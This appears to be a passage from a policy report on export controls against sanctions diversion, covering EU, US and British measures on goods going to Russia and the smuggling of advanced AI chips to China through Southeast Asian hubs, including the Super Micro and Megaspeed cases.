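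BIS also asked exporters to do some of the checking themselves. For the nine highest-priority codes, it recommended questions to ask customers before a sale and supplied a sample form for customers to sign, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*. The form collects some of the same information as a licence application, but nobody in government reviews it before the goods leave. Exporters can also search the Trade Integrity Project, an online tool that identifies companies and universities involved in trading high-priority items, according to the logistics company Mohawk Global.

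The size of the trade is probably one reason BIS did not put whole hubs under licence. Tier 1 covers nearly every kind of integrated circuit, and the likely hubs include some of the world's main electronics producers. Akin Gump's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026) lists 13 destinations where Britain asks exporters of high-priority items to take extra care. They include Kazakhstan, Turkey and the Emirates, but also China, India, Malaysia and Vietnam. Requiring a licence for every chip sent to all 13 would have covered a large share of the world's electronics trade, most of it honest. As in the earlier screening example, officials would have blocked many honest sales for each diversion they stopped.

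American licences would also not have covered much of the supply. A bearing made in Germany may not be subject to the EAR, so a Turkish importer who had to wait for an American bearing could buy the German one instead. The United States also wanted help from the governments of several hubs. Turkey is a NATO ally, and the Emirates had lobbied effectively against a listing in 2007.

Finally, a destination-wide requirement would have filled a smaller legal gap than usual, because re-exporting these items to Russia already required an American licence, wherever the seller was. BIS needed to know which sellers were breaking the rule, and it could act on that information faster by naming a company than by writing a rule for a country.

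### What naming companies can and cannot do

A trader can get around this approach by setting up a new company within days. If BIS had listed the trading company in the earlier motor controller example, its owner would have lost little.

The Council of the European Union made this argument about cryptocurrency in April 2026. It had sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in February 2025, but other Russian companies took over the business. The Council concluded that listing more exchanges one by one would probably lead to new ones, so it banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. In November the European Commission was preparing to propose a similar ban on dealings with all of Kyrgyzstan's crypto companies, according to an unnamed EU official cited in 24.kg's *EU proposes restrictions on transactions with Kyrgyzstan’s crypto companies*. The member states had not adopted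 it by 27 November.

But naming works better against companies that have something to lose. The same regulation of April 2026 removed three Tajik and two Chinese banks from an EU list because they had closed loopholes and ended the business for which they were listed. The Tajik banks had been under the ban for little more than five months. A bank cannot easily reopen under another name, and it needs foreign partners. This suggests that governments may achieve more by listing the banks and large distributors that serve small traders than by listing the traders.

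In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced another 51 listings of companies that had supported Russia's arms industry or helped it avoid sanctions. Of these, 27 were outside Russia, including 14 in China and Hong Kong, four in Turkey, three in Kyrgyzstan and two in Kazakhstan.

### Britain's written notice

Until 13 May 2026, British officials who suspected that a shipment of unlisted goods would end up in Russia could do little more than advise the exporter of the risk. The exporter was free to send the goods anyway, and officials could prosecute only after the goods had reached Russia.

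The Sanctions End-Use Controls now let officials require a licence for a particular export. They apply to goods that British sanctions bar from a country but that are not on Britain's ordinary control lists. They cover every British sanctions programme with trade restrictions beyond an arms embargo, including those on Russia, Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Under a notice rule, the exporter needs no licence until the government informs it in writing that the goods are at risk of diversion. Under the rules on Russia, which Akin Gump quotes, officials may give this notice if the goods "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part," for Russia. Unlike the American rule on Iran, this low threshold lets officials stop an order from a distributor who may send only a tenth of his stock on to Russia.

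The notice identifies the shipment and tells the exporter to apply for a licence. Often the goods will already be at the port. Border officers can hold them while the government decides, or return them if the exporter undertakes not to send them without a licence. Bringing the goods to the border is not an offence.

The exporter applies to the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation, part of the Department for Business and Trade. It cannot apply in advance as a precaution. The UK government's guidance for businesses, *Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026), tells exporters to wait until officials inform them. This keeps the number of applications down, but an exporter with doubts about a customer cannot get an official answer before it packs the goods.

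When deciding whether to grant a licence, officials consider what the goods could do, the risks posed by the customer and route, the exporter's record and any intelligence they have. They grant the licence, perhaps with conditions, if the exporter can show that the goods are not going on to a sanctioned country. The guidance sets no deadline for a decision.

An exporter who ships without a licence after receiving a notice commits a criminal offence. The authorities can seize the goods, refuse or revoke other licences, publish the company's name, fine it or prosecute it. They can sometimes fine a company that did not know it was in breach. The government no longer has to prove where the goods ended up.

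The guidance illustrates the process with invented cases. In one, a British company sends industrial cooling systems to a distributor in Central Asia. Customs officers stop them at the port and refer the details to the Department for Business and Trade, which warns the company in writing that the distributor is likely to send the systems on to a sanctioned Russian buyer. The company applies for a licence, which officials refuse. The company then tightens its checks on customers and stops trading with the distributor.

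The refusal keeps those cooling systems out of Russia. But the distributor is still in business, and it now knows that British officials suspect it. It can order similar systems from an Italian maker, or set up a new company to order from another British maker. Officials would have to spot the pattern again. The control depends on what officials know and how many consignments they can examine in the short time before a ship leaves.

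The EU has a similar power. According to EUR-Lex, in 2025 it gave member states the option to require authorisation for certain exports to any third country once they have told the exporter that the goods may be going to Russia. The British version covers more goods and more sanctioned countries.

Britain could also introduce a destination-wide licence requirement. Its Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation does not intend to require licences for a whole class of goods going to a particular country, but it "reserves the right to do so".

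| | EU: Article 12f | United States: lists and letters | Britain: end-use controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a sale subject to control | The goods' customs code and the country | The buyer's name, or a letter to the supplier | A written notice about the export |
| Who must agree | All 27 member states | American officials | British officials |
| Effect on honest buyers in the hub | They lose access to the goods, with few exceptions | Little, unless suppliers become wary of the whole country | Delay or refusal if officials stop their order |
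| How a diverter might respond | Order through another country or declare another code | Set up a new company | Use another supplier or a more convincing story |

### What trade figures can establish about volume

According to the Council, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority items from the EU had grown almost ninefold and its exports to Russia thirteenfold. Percentages alone cannot establish how much of the new trade was diversion, because that depends on how large each flow was before the war, and the recitals do not give the amounts.

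The Council's percentages are consistent with very different shares of the extra imports going on to Russia. If Kyrgyzstan had imported €10 million of these goods from the EU before the war and sent €1 million to Russia, the new figures would be €90 million and €13 million. Imports would have grown by €80 million and exports to Russia by €12 million, so at most 15% of the extra imports would have gone on to Russia through recorded trade. If it had sent Russia €5 million before the war, those exports would have grown by €60 million, and the share could be as high as 75%.

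Even with the amounts, the estimated European share could be too high, because the exports to Russia may include Chinese or American goods as well as European ones. It could also be too low if some trade went unrecorded. Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Kazakhstan, which lies between the other two, all belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union, so goods can travel between them without the declarations that an ordinary border requires.

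Some goods may never reach the hub. The direct road from the EU to Kyrgyzstan crosses Russia, and a driver can unload there. Analysts look for this by comparing two records of the same trade. If EU countries report €90 million of exports to Kyrgyzstan and Kyrgyz customs report €50 million of imports from the EU, the €40 million gap suggests that goods went missing on the way, although differences in timing, valuation and recording of origin usually account for part of it. To close this route, the EU banned the transit through Russia of goods that could help the Russian military in 2023, and it added more goods to the ban in 2026.

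Kyrgyz imports might have risen even without the war, so a more careful study would compare growth in imports of high-priority items with growth in imports of similar goods that the EU still allowed Russia to buy. A construction boom would raise both, whereas diversion would mainly raise imports of the banned items, because Russian buyers could order the other goods directly.

The share of lost trade that returns through other countries depends heavily on the product. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) measures this for crude oil, which Russia exports, whereas it imports weapon parts. In the year after the EU embargo and G7 price cap, purchases by countries in the sanctions coalition fell by about 2 million barrels a day. Sales to Asia and Oceania rose by about 1.8 million barrels a day, replacing some 90% of the lost trade.

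For machinery and specialised inputs, the same paper assumes that 50% to 80% of trade is lost and the rest finds a new route. It did not estimate this range directly, so the range is not evidence of how much is diverted to Russia. Machines are likely to be harder to redirect than oil, because a machining centre needs installation, software and spare parts, and the maker may notice a request for support from an unexpected country. Ordinary chips fit neither group well, because few companies can make them but they are about as easy to resell as oil.

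### Price as a measure of effect

An export control can hurt an arms maker by making its supplies more expensive, even if it does not stop them. A Russian factory that buys through Bishkek pays the ordinary price plus the extra freight and the margins of everyone who took a risk in supplying it. Analysts can estimate this premium by dividing a shipment's value by its quantity and comparing the result with what the same suppliers charge buyers in countries that are not under sanctions.

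Higher prices can also raise the value of trade while its volume falls. If a factory that used to buy 1,000 chips at $10 each now buys 600 at $25, its spending rises from $10,000 to $15,000. Its imports are up by half in value, although it gets 40% fewer chips and pays 150% more for each. If the Council's percentages for Kyrgyzstan measure value, as trade statistics usually do, some of the increase may come from higher prices rather than more goods.

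The calculation works best when all the goods under a code are alike. It could be badly misleading for code 8517 62. If a country switches from cheap office routers to expensive telecoms equipment, the average price will jump even if no seller has raised a price. Traders may also overstate prices to move money abroad, or understate them to save duty.

A price premium is a poor guide to how many weapons a factory can build. If the motor controller in a $20,000 drone costs $50, doubling its price adds 0.25% to the drone's cost. The factory will pay, and the higher price may attract new smugglers. A high premium is more likely to reduce purchases of goods that make up a larger part of the cost, such as machine tools.

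The premium is more informative when a hub changes its rules. If the price in Russia hardly moves after the change, buyers probably had another route ready at about the same cost. If the price jumps and then falls back over several months, the change hurt buyers until traders found a new route. A lasting increase would be better evidence that the hub was hard to replace.

### What happened after the ban on Kyrgyzstan

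The Kyrgyz case should eventually allow such a test, because the EU barred two codes on a known date and did not bar the other 48. The main question is how much of the barred trade moved to other routes. Suppose EU exports of machining centres to Kyrgyzstan fall from €10 million a month to nothing, while exports to Kazakhstan rise from €5 million to €12 million. If exports of comparable goods to Kazakhstan grew by 20% over the same period, machining centres would probably have reached €6 million there anyway. The remaining €6 million would suggest that 60% of the Kyrgyz trade had moved to Kazakhstan. An analyst would need to repeat the calculation for Uzbekistan, Turkey and other likely routes, and check whether traders had begun to declare machining centres under a neighbouring code.

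The evidence so far concerns the Kyrgyz government's response, not trade. In May 2026 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's representative on sanctions, said Kyrgyzstan had reacted constructively, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions*. He also wanted the EU to use Article 12f more widely, because its exports of certain goods to countries across Central Asia and the Caucasus had risen sharply. Ukraine's praise for Kyrgyzstan is more noteworthy because Ukraine has an interest in stricter controls.

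On 9 June, less than seven weeks after the ban, the EU held a full-day seminar in Bishkek on its sanctions. According to *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny* (Bland, 2026), the seminar was meant for Kyrgyz companies, banks, logistics operators and crypto businesses.

By 20 October, 52 Kyrgyz companies had stopped operating, another 57 were in compulsory liquidation and state-owned banks had closed more than 240 accounts. *Sanctions Compliance*, in The Times of Central Asia, reports these figures from the economy minister, Bakyt Sydykov. By 5 November, two banks had ended relations with a total of 284 companies, according to economy ministry figures reported by 24.kg.

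This is much more than the Council had found in April, when it said that repeated requests had not led to sufficient measures. It suggests that a listing can get a government to act where talks have failed, although the ban was not the only pressure on Kyrgyzstan. On the same day, the EU barred dealings with two Kyrgyz banks, Keremet and Capital Bank of Central Asia. Banks that fear the same treatment have a reason to drop suspicious clients, whatever happens to trade in machining centres.

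It is also unclear how much diversion the closures prevented. If the 109 companies were shells, their owners could open new ones in Kyrgyzstan, or across the border in Kazakhstan, where the April ban on the two codes does not apply. Kyrgyzstan depends on Russia for much of its trade and, as vb.kg's article explains, wants to keep both those ties and its access to European equipment. Its government may therefore close enough companies to satisfy Brussels without checking every lorry that heads north.

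## How advanced chips are diverted

Russian arms makers mostly wanted ordinary parts, but Chinese technology companies want some of the world's most advanced chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The United States has required a licence to send such chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rule a year later. But until November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy them without a licence, unless they were headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Re-exporting the chips to China without a licence was illegal, so smugglers needed a buyer in Southeast Asia who would order them and pass them on.

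### Why chips are easy to divert

Chips are worth a great deal for their weight. Epoch AI, which tracks the world's AI computing power, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that $2.5 billion of servers in one alleged scheme held about 80,000 chips. That is roughly $31,000 a chip, or $250,000 for an eight-chip server. Such a server weighs about 140 kg, so it is worth about $1,800 a kilogram. A machining centre, one of the two goods that the EU barred from Kyrgyzstan, might cost $300,000 and weigh six tonnes, which is $50 a kilogram.

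If air freight costs $10 a kilogram, a flight adds about 0.6% to the price of the server and 20% to the price of the machine. A chip smuggler can therefore afford a long detour, and can switch hubs at little cost if one becomes difficult to use.

Chips are also standard parts. Most AI developers already write their software for Nvidia's chips, so a smuggler who loses one customer can sell the same servers to another. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) cited data showing that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips. They estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China. That gap narrowed in 2026, when Washington began licensing better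 chips for China.

Buyers in China can find smuggled chips fairly easily, partly because Chinese law does not forbid their sale. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Server sellers who stated how much stock they had claimed an average of about 1,200 chips. Some of the listings were probably fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public website, so the search is better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

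Reports of prices in this market conflict. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more in China than legal ones did in the United States, while Epoch AI put resale prices at up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's. As with Russian imports, a small premium would suggest that the controls had not made the goods much scarcer. But even a 50% premium would bring in $125,000 on one eight-chip server. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's entire export enforcement budget of $55 million that year.

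Finally, Nvidia typically sells its chips to server makers rather than to the companies that will use them. The server makers sell to data centres and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law gives sellers little reason to ask where the chips go next, because a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to fine companies for violations they did not know about.

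### What works against the smuggler

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the opposite argument about weight. According to Head Topics, he said that a Grace Blackwell system, which fills a whole rack, weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and will not fit into a backpack. This is true, but smugglers use freight companies. The rack holds 72 chips, so even at the $31,000 a chip used in the earlier calculation, it would be worth about $1,250 a kilogram, 25 times the machining centre's value per kilogram.

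Power and cooling requirements can help investigators detect diversion. An eight-chip server draws at least 10 kilowatts under heavy load, so 80,000 chips need about 100 megawatts before cooling. A company that claims to run that many must have a large data centre and an electricity contract to match, and an inspector can check both. The same requirements do little to stop diverted chips from being used in China, which has large data centres of its own.

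According to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Nvidia also argues that smuggled servers are often useful only briefly because they get no official support or software updates. That should lower what buyers will pay, but Epoch AI believes they pay more than the manufacturer's price. If so, they must be able to do without the support or get it elsewhere.

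### How many chips reached China

Researchers initially thought the trade was small. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. By June 2025, after six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought in about 140,000 in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

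The estimate comes from a probability model, not a count of chips. The model breaks the trade down into quantities such as the number of vendors and the number of chips each sells in a year, gives each quantity a range based on press reports, and combines the ranges. The result is sensitive to these inputs. If 75 vendors sell 1,600 chips each, the total is 120,000 a year, but doubling both numbers raises it to 480,000.

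Epoch AI extended this work in April 2026. It estimated that smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, had earlier made a lower estimate based on the CNAS figure.

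| Estimate (90% range) | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI reasoned that every smuggled chip must first leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so it estimated the total at both points. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as CNAS had done, and got 700,000.

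The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion were real and made up a quarter of the total, smugglers moved 520,000. The total would be 1.3 million if the share were a tenth, and about 160,000 if it were 80%. Nobody has good evidence on which share is closest to the truth.

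The 282,000 figure also depends on two cases that no court has fully tested, since the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations make up about 90% of it. By contrast, the case of a company called Hao Global, in which a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China, involved 1,776 chips. Epoch AI did allow for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips had gone missing.

The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because both rely on some of the same journalism and the resale estimate borrows its main assumptions from CNAS. Averaging them narrowed the final range, but both could be wrong in the same direction if the press reports are misleading. Grunewald and Fist also cite Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue, which is weak evidence on its own because a company can buy through Singapore and take delivery elsewhere.

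Still, the estimates help show whether requiring licences for exports to a hub is worthwhile. If smugglers took 3% of the world's chips, and all of those passed through hubs that received 15% of the world's chips, then one in five chips sent to the hubs was diverted. At that rate, officials in the earlier screening example stopped three diversions for each honest sale they blocked. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the rate would be closer to one in eleven, and officials would stop slightly more diversions than honest sales.

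### Nvidia's denials

Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. Nvidia has said that it insists its partners obey the export rules, and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". The last claim has some merit, because widespread smuggling gives the US government a reason to restrict sales to whole countries, which could cost Nvidia more than the smuggled chips bring in. But Nvidia or its partners are still paid for smuggled chips.

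His claim is no longer tenable. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that by November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Some defendants in chip cases have pleaded guilty. Nvidia's defenders argue more narrowly that the company may have had no verified evidence and cannot follow every product after a sale. That is plausible for chips that have passed through three resellers, but it is also a reason to require someone to identify the final user before the chips leave.

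### The warning signs of May 2025

BIS tried to get sellers to do this themselves. On 13 May 2025 it published BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 warning signs. They amount to the following:

- The customer bought no advanced chips before the controls of October 2022, or has bought far more since.
- It gives a home address for a commercial quantity of chips, or an address that several businesses use, such as a virtual office.
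- Its address is the same as, or similar to, that of a company on an American blacklist.
- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language.
- The seller cannot find out where the chips will be installed, or whether the customer or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country.
- The company receiving the chips is in a business that does not normally need them, such as freight forwarding.
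- The purchaser is in a country for which the chips already need a licence.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.
- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, to get a signed statement of the end use, and to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor. It recommended extra scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre could hold up to 8,000 chips, based on the earlier figures.

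Some of these signs are much more useful than others. A first purchase of advanced chips after October 2022 is a weak sign, because the commercial boom in AI began at about the same time as the controls, and many honest cloud companies bought their first advanced chips after that date. A seller who refused all such buyers would lose much of its market. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when a buyer's data centre lacks enough electricity to run the chips.

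The guidance did not require a licence for any new country. Like BIS's warning letters about Russia, it made it harder for companies to claim they didn't know about diversion, and it told them not to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning inconvenient facts. But the seller still judged the answers, and it made no money if it turned a customer away.

### Super Micro

In the largest criminal case, the people selling the chips are themselves under suspicion. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. The company is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

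According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as though for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. According to the indictment, most of the servers were diverted, but prosecutors do not put a figure on how much of the rest was.

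As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that the defendants got the holds lifted and helped produce false documents showing that the buyer had enough data-centre capacity. The defendants also allegedly deceived the company's auditors in August 2025 and tried to deceive a Commerce Department inspector that December.

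In October 2026 the contractor pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that the co-founder had pleaded not guilty, with trial set for 2 November, and that the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive. It also described the buyer as based in Thailand.

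If Thailand had been under a destination-wide licence requirement, Super Micro would have had to apply before shipping. The November 2026 rule exempts some chips for American-owned companies, but a Thai buyer would not have qualified. Officials would have seen that the buyer wanted enough chips to need about 100 megawatts, and could have asked where it planned to put them. According to the indictment, the buyer could not store or use that many.

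Even if a licence had been required, the sale might have gone through if officials had relied on documents. Super Micro would have prepared the application, and the defendants had allegedly already misled its compliance staff with false documents. To uncover the deception, an official would have had to visit the site or check with the local electricity company. A licence requirement would have helped mainly by prompting checks before the sale. The Commerce Department's inspector arrived in December 2025, at least six months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China.

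### The Singapore fraud cases

Singapore's prosecutors have relied on fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud by false representation over purchases of servers. They charged a fourth person in April 2026, and in July they brought further charges against all four and charged four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). By then the police had seized or frozen more than $56 million of assets, presumably in Singapore dollars. The charges have not been proven in court.

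The original case concerned servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist say the suspects misrepresented where the servers would end up. A fraud charge suits this kind of case because the offence is the buyer's false statement to the seller, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the buyer broke an American export rule. They must still show that the statement was false, and much of the evidence for that is abroad.

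Singapore's home affairs ministry described the difficulty of tracing servers in a November 2026 statement, reported in Head Topics' *Singapore Bars Alice Huang from Re-entry After Megaspeed Investigation Warning*. Companies under investigation had bought servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They needed records from the countries at both ends of the route, and said that Super Micro, which had supplied servers relevant to the investigation, had cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore had asked American officials for help several times since July 2025.

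A licence requirement for Singapore alone would not have applied to these sales if the paperwork named Malaysia as the final destination. The 2026 rule covers both countries.

If a licence had been required, the seller would have told American officials who the buyer said the end user was. That alone would not have exposed a false account, but officials could have checked it with the supposed user in Malaysia before the servers left, when they could still have stopped the shipment by sending a letter refusing the licence. Singapore's police have spent more than a year and a half trying to reconstruct the same facts.

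### Megaspeed

Unlike the buyer in the Super Micro case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had real data centres with a large number of chips in them. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, which together with other hardware were worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The claim that chips are missing is based on the difference of about 50,000. Megaspeed could have sent those chips to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not counted.

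The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but a joint statement by the two departments in November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed.

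On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, the blacklist it had also used against companies suspected of supplying Russia. BIS cited the "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). BIS can make that judgement without proving that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police are still investigating the company, although they concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to establish that its former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations.

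The listing came just after the new country-wide licence requirement but brought a stricter review policy. BIS presumes that it will deny a licence to a listed company, whereas under the country rule alone Megaspeed could have hoped for approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that BIS had left out a designation that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. The omission could matter because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesman replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right about advanced chips, because a separate rule already brings them under American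 jurisdiction worldwide.

A licence application would probably not have exposed Megaspeed as suspicious on its first order, because the company could have shown officials a working data centre with enough power. Questions about ownership might have been harder to answer, since Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, and a Chinese parent would have brought it under the existing controls. Officials could also have required a count of the chips bought under earlier licences before granting new ones. If 50,000 chips were missing, repeated counts would have shown a shortfall well before it grew that large.

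A licence would have made more difference after 2024, when the Commerce Department already had suspicions. Until November 2026, sellers could keep supplying Megaspeed unless BIS acted. Nvidia's own ban in June 2025 did not necessarily bind every reseller. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a partisan conservative site, reports that McGuire says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted the company on the list for months.

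BIS had the power to cut Megaspeed off but did not use it. A licence requirement would have stopped Megaspeed's chips from shipping until officials reached a decision, though it would not have made officials more decisive. It would also have delayed chips for any honest data centre whose application was in the same queue.

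## The 2023 chip licence rule and the United Arab Emirates

In 2023, the year Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips, BIS started to require licences for advanced chips going to more than 40 countries. These included the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had avoided a place in Country Group C sixteen years earlier, but not Singapore. The UAE spent much of the next three years trying to get out of the requirement. During that time the American government obtained concessions from it, some of which had little to do with diversion.

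### What the rule of October 2023 changed

BIS's first chip controls, in October 2022, applied to China and Macau. The new rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended them to countries in three of the EAR's country groups. Countries in D:1 raise national security concerns, those in D:4 raise concerns about missile technology, and those in D:5, including China, are under a US arms embargo. BIS exempted any country that was also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners. Israel, for example, was in both D:4 and A:6, so its companies could still buy chips without a licence.

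The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it wanted to "further impair diversion channels" through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. A Chinese company can train its models in such a data centre without smuggling chips into China.

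The rule sorted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the most tightly controlled tier. BIS also put smaller chips in that tier if they had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. Without the density test, a buyer could have used three smaller chips to match one controlled chip.

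Somewhat weaker data-centre chips also needed a licence, but a new licence exception covered most sales. Exporters to China and the rest of D:5 had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Exporters to the other countries needed only a written purchase order, provided the buyer and the use were not military.

The licence requirement on the stronger chips was also mild for most of the newly covered countries. BIS would presume approval for shipments to D:1 and D:4 countries unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. It would presume denial for those buyers and for all shipments to Macau and D:5 countries. A university in Kazakhstan could therefore expect to get its chips, but a Chinese company's Kazakh subsidiary could not. A front company with no visible link to China would have had the same presumption of approval as the university.

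In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided, among other conditions, that the chips are on sale in the United States. Chinese companies may now be able to buy those chips legally, so the case for policing third countries rests more on newer generations.

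### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company could get around a licence requirement for listed countries by buying its chips in a country that was not on the list. From November 2023, BIS therefore also required a licence to send advanced chips to any other country, including Germany and Japan, if the seller knew that the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers abroad to train their AI models.

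The requirement works only if the buyer is recognisably Chinese. It does not cover a Malaysian-owned data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese company, because the chips go to the Malaysian owner. BIS knew of the general problem in 2023 and asked cloud providers what customer checks it might require.

In January 2025 BIS moved the part of the requirement that covered the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide rule. Exporters were unsure whether they could now sell to Chinese subsidiaries outside the D groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that they could not. The requirement for Chinese-owned companies was older than the worldwide rule, so BIS had never stopped enforcing it.

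In the same guidance, BIS allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. This protects companies that misread the rules in good faith. It may also let some Chinese-owned data centres abroad keep running on chips they should not have received.

The licence requirement may have become stricter when it moved into the worldwide rule. The 2023 version applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of where the chips were going. The BIS guidance requires a licence whenever the chips are for a company with a Chinese parent, and does not mention knowledge. If BIS enforces the requirement that way, a seller could be liable even if it failed to discover the parent.

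### A list drawn up for other purposes

BIS used existing country groups, which it had compiled because of security concerns, missile proliferation and arms embargoes, rather than choosing countries according to where smugglers were getting chips. Mongolia and Tajikistan came under the rule through group D:1, and Somalia through D:5, although none of them was a likely market for thousands of data-centre chips. The formal reason for including the Emirates was missile technology, not their long record as a place where traders resell controlled goods.

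Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were in none of the three groups. The criteria BIS drafted for Group C in 2007, such as transshipment volume and a country's record on diversion, would at least have drawn attention to them.

Using the existing country groups let BIS write the rule quickly. Exporters already knew the lists, and no government could complain that BIS had singled it out over chips. Including countries that buy few chips added little work, since they would generate few applications. Leaving out countries such as Singapore mattered more. A licence requirement for Singapore would have burdened a close partner with a large electronics trade, but it would also have applied to companies like Megaspeed from the start.

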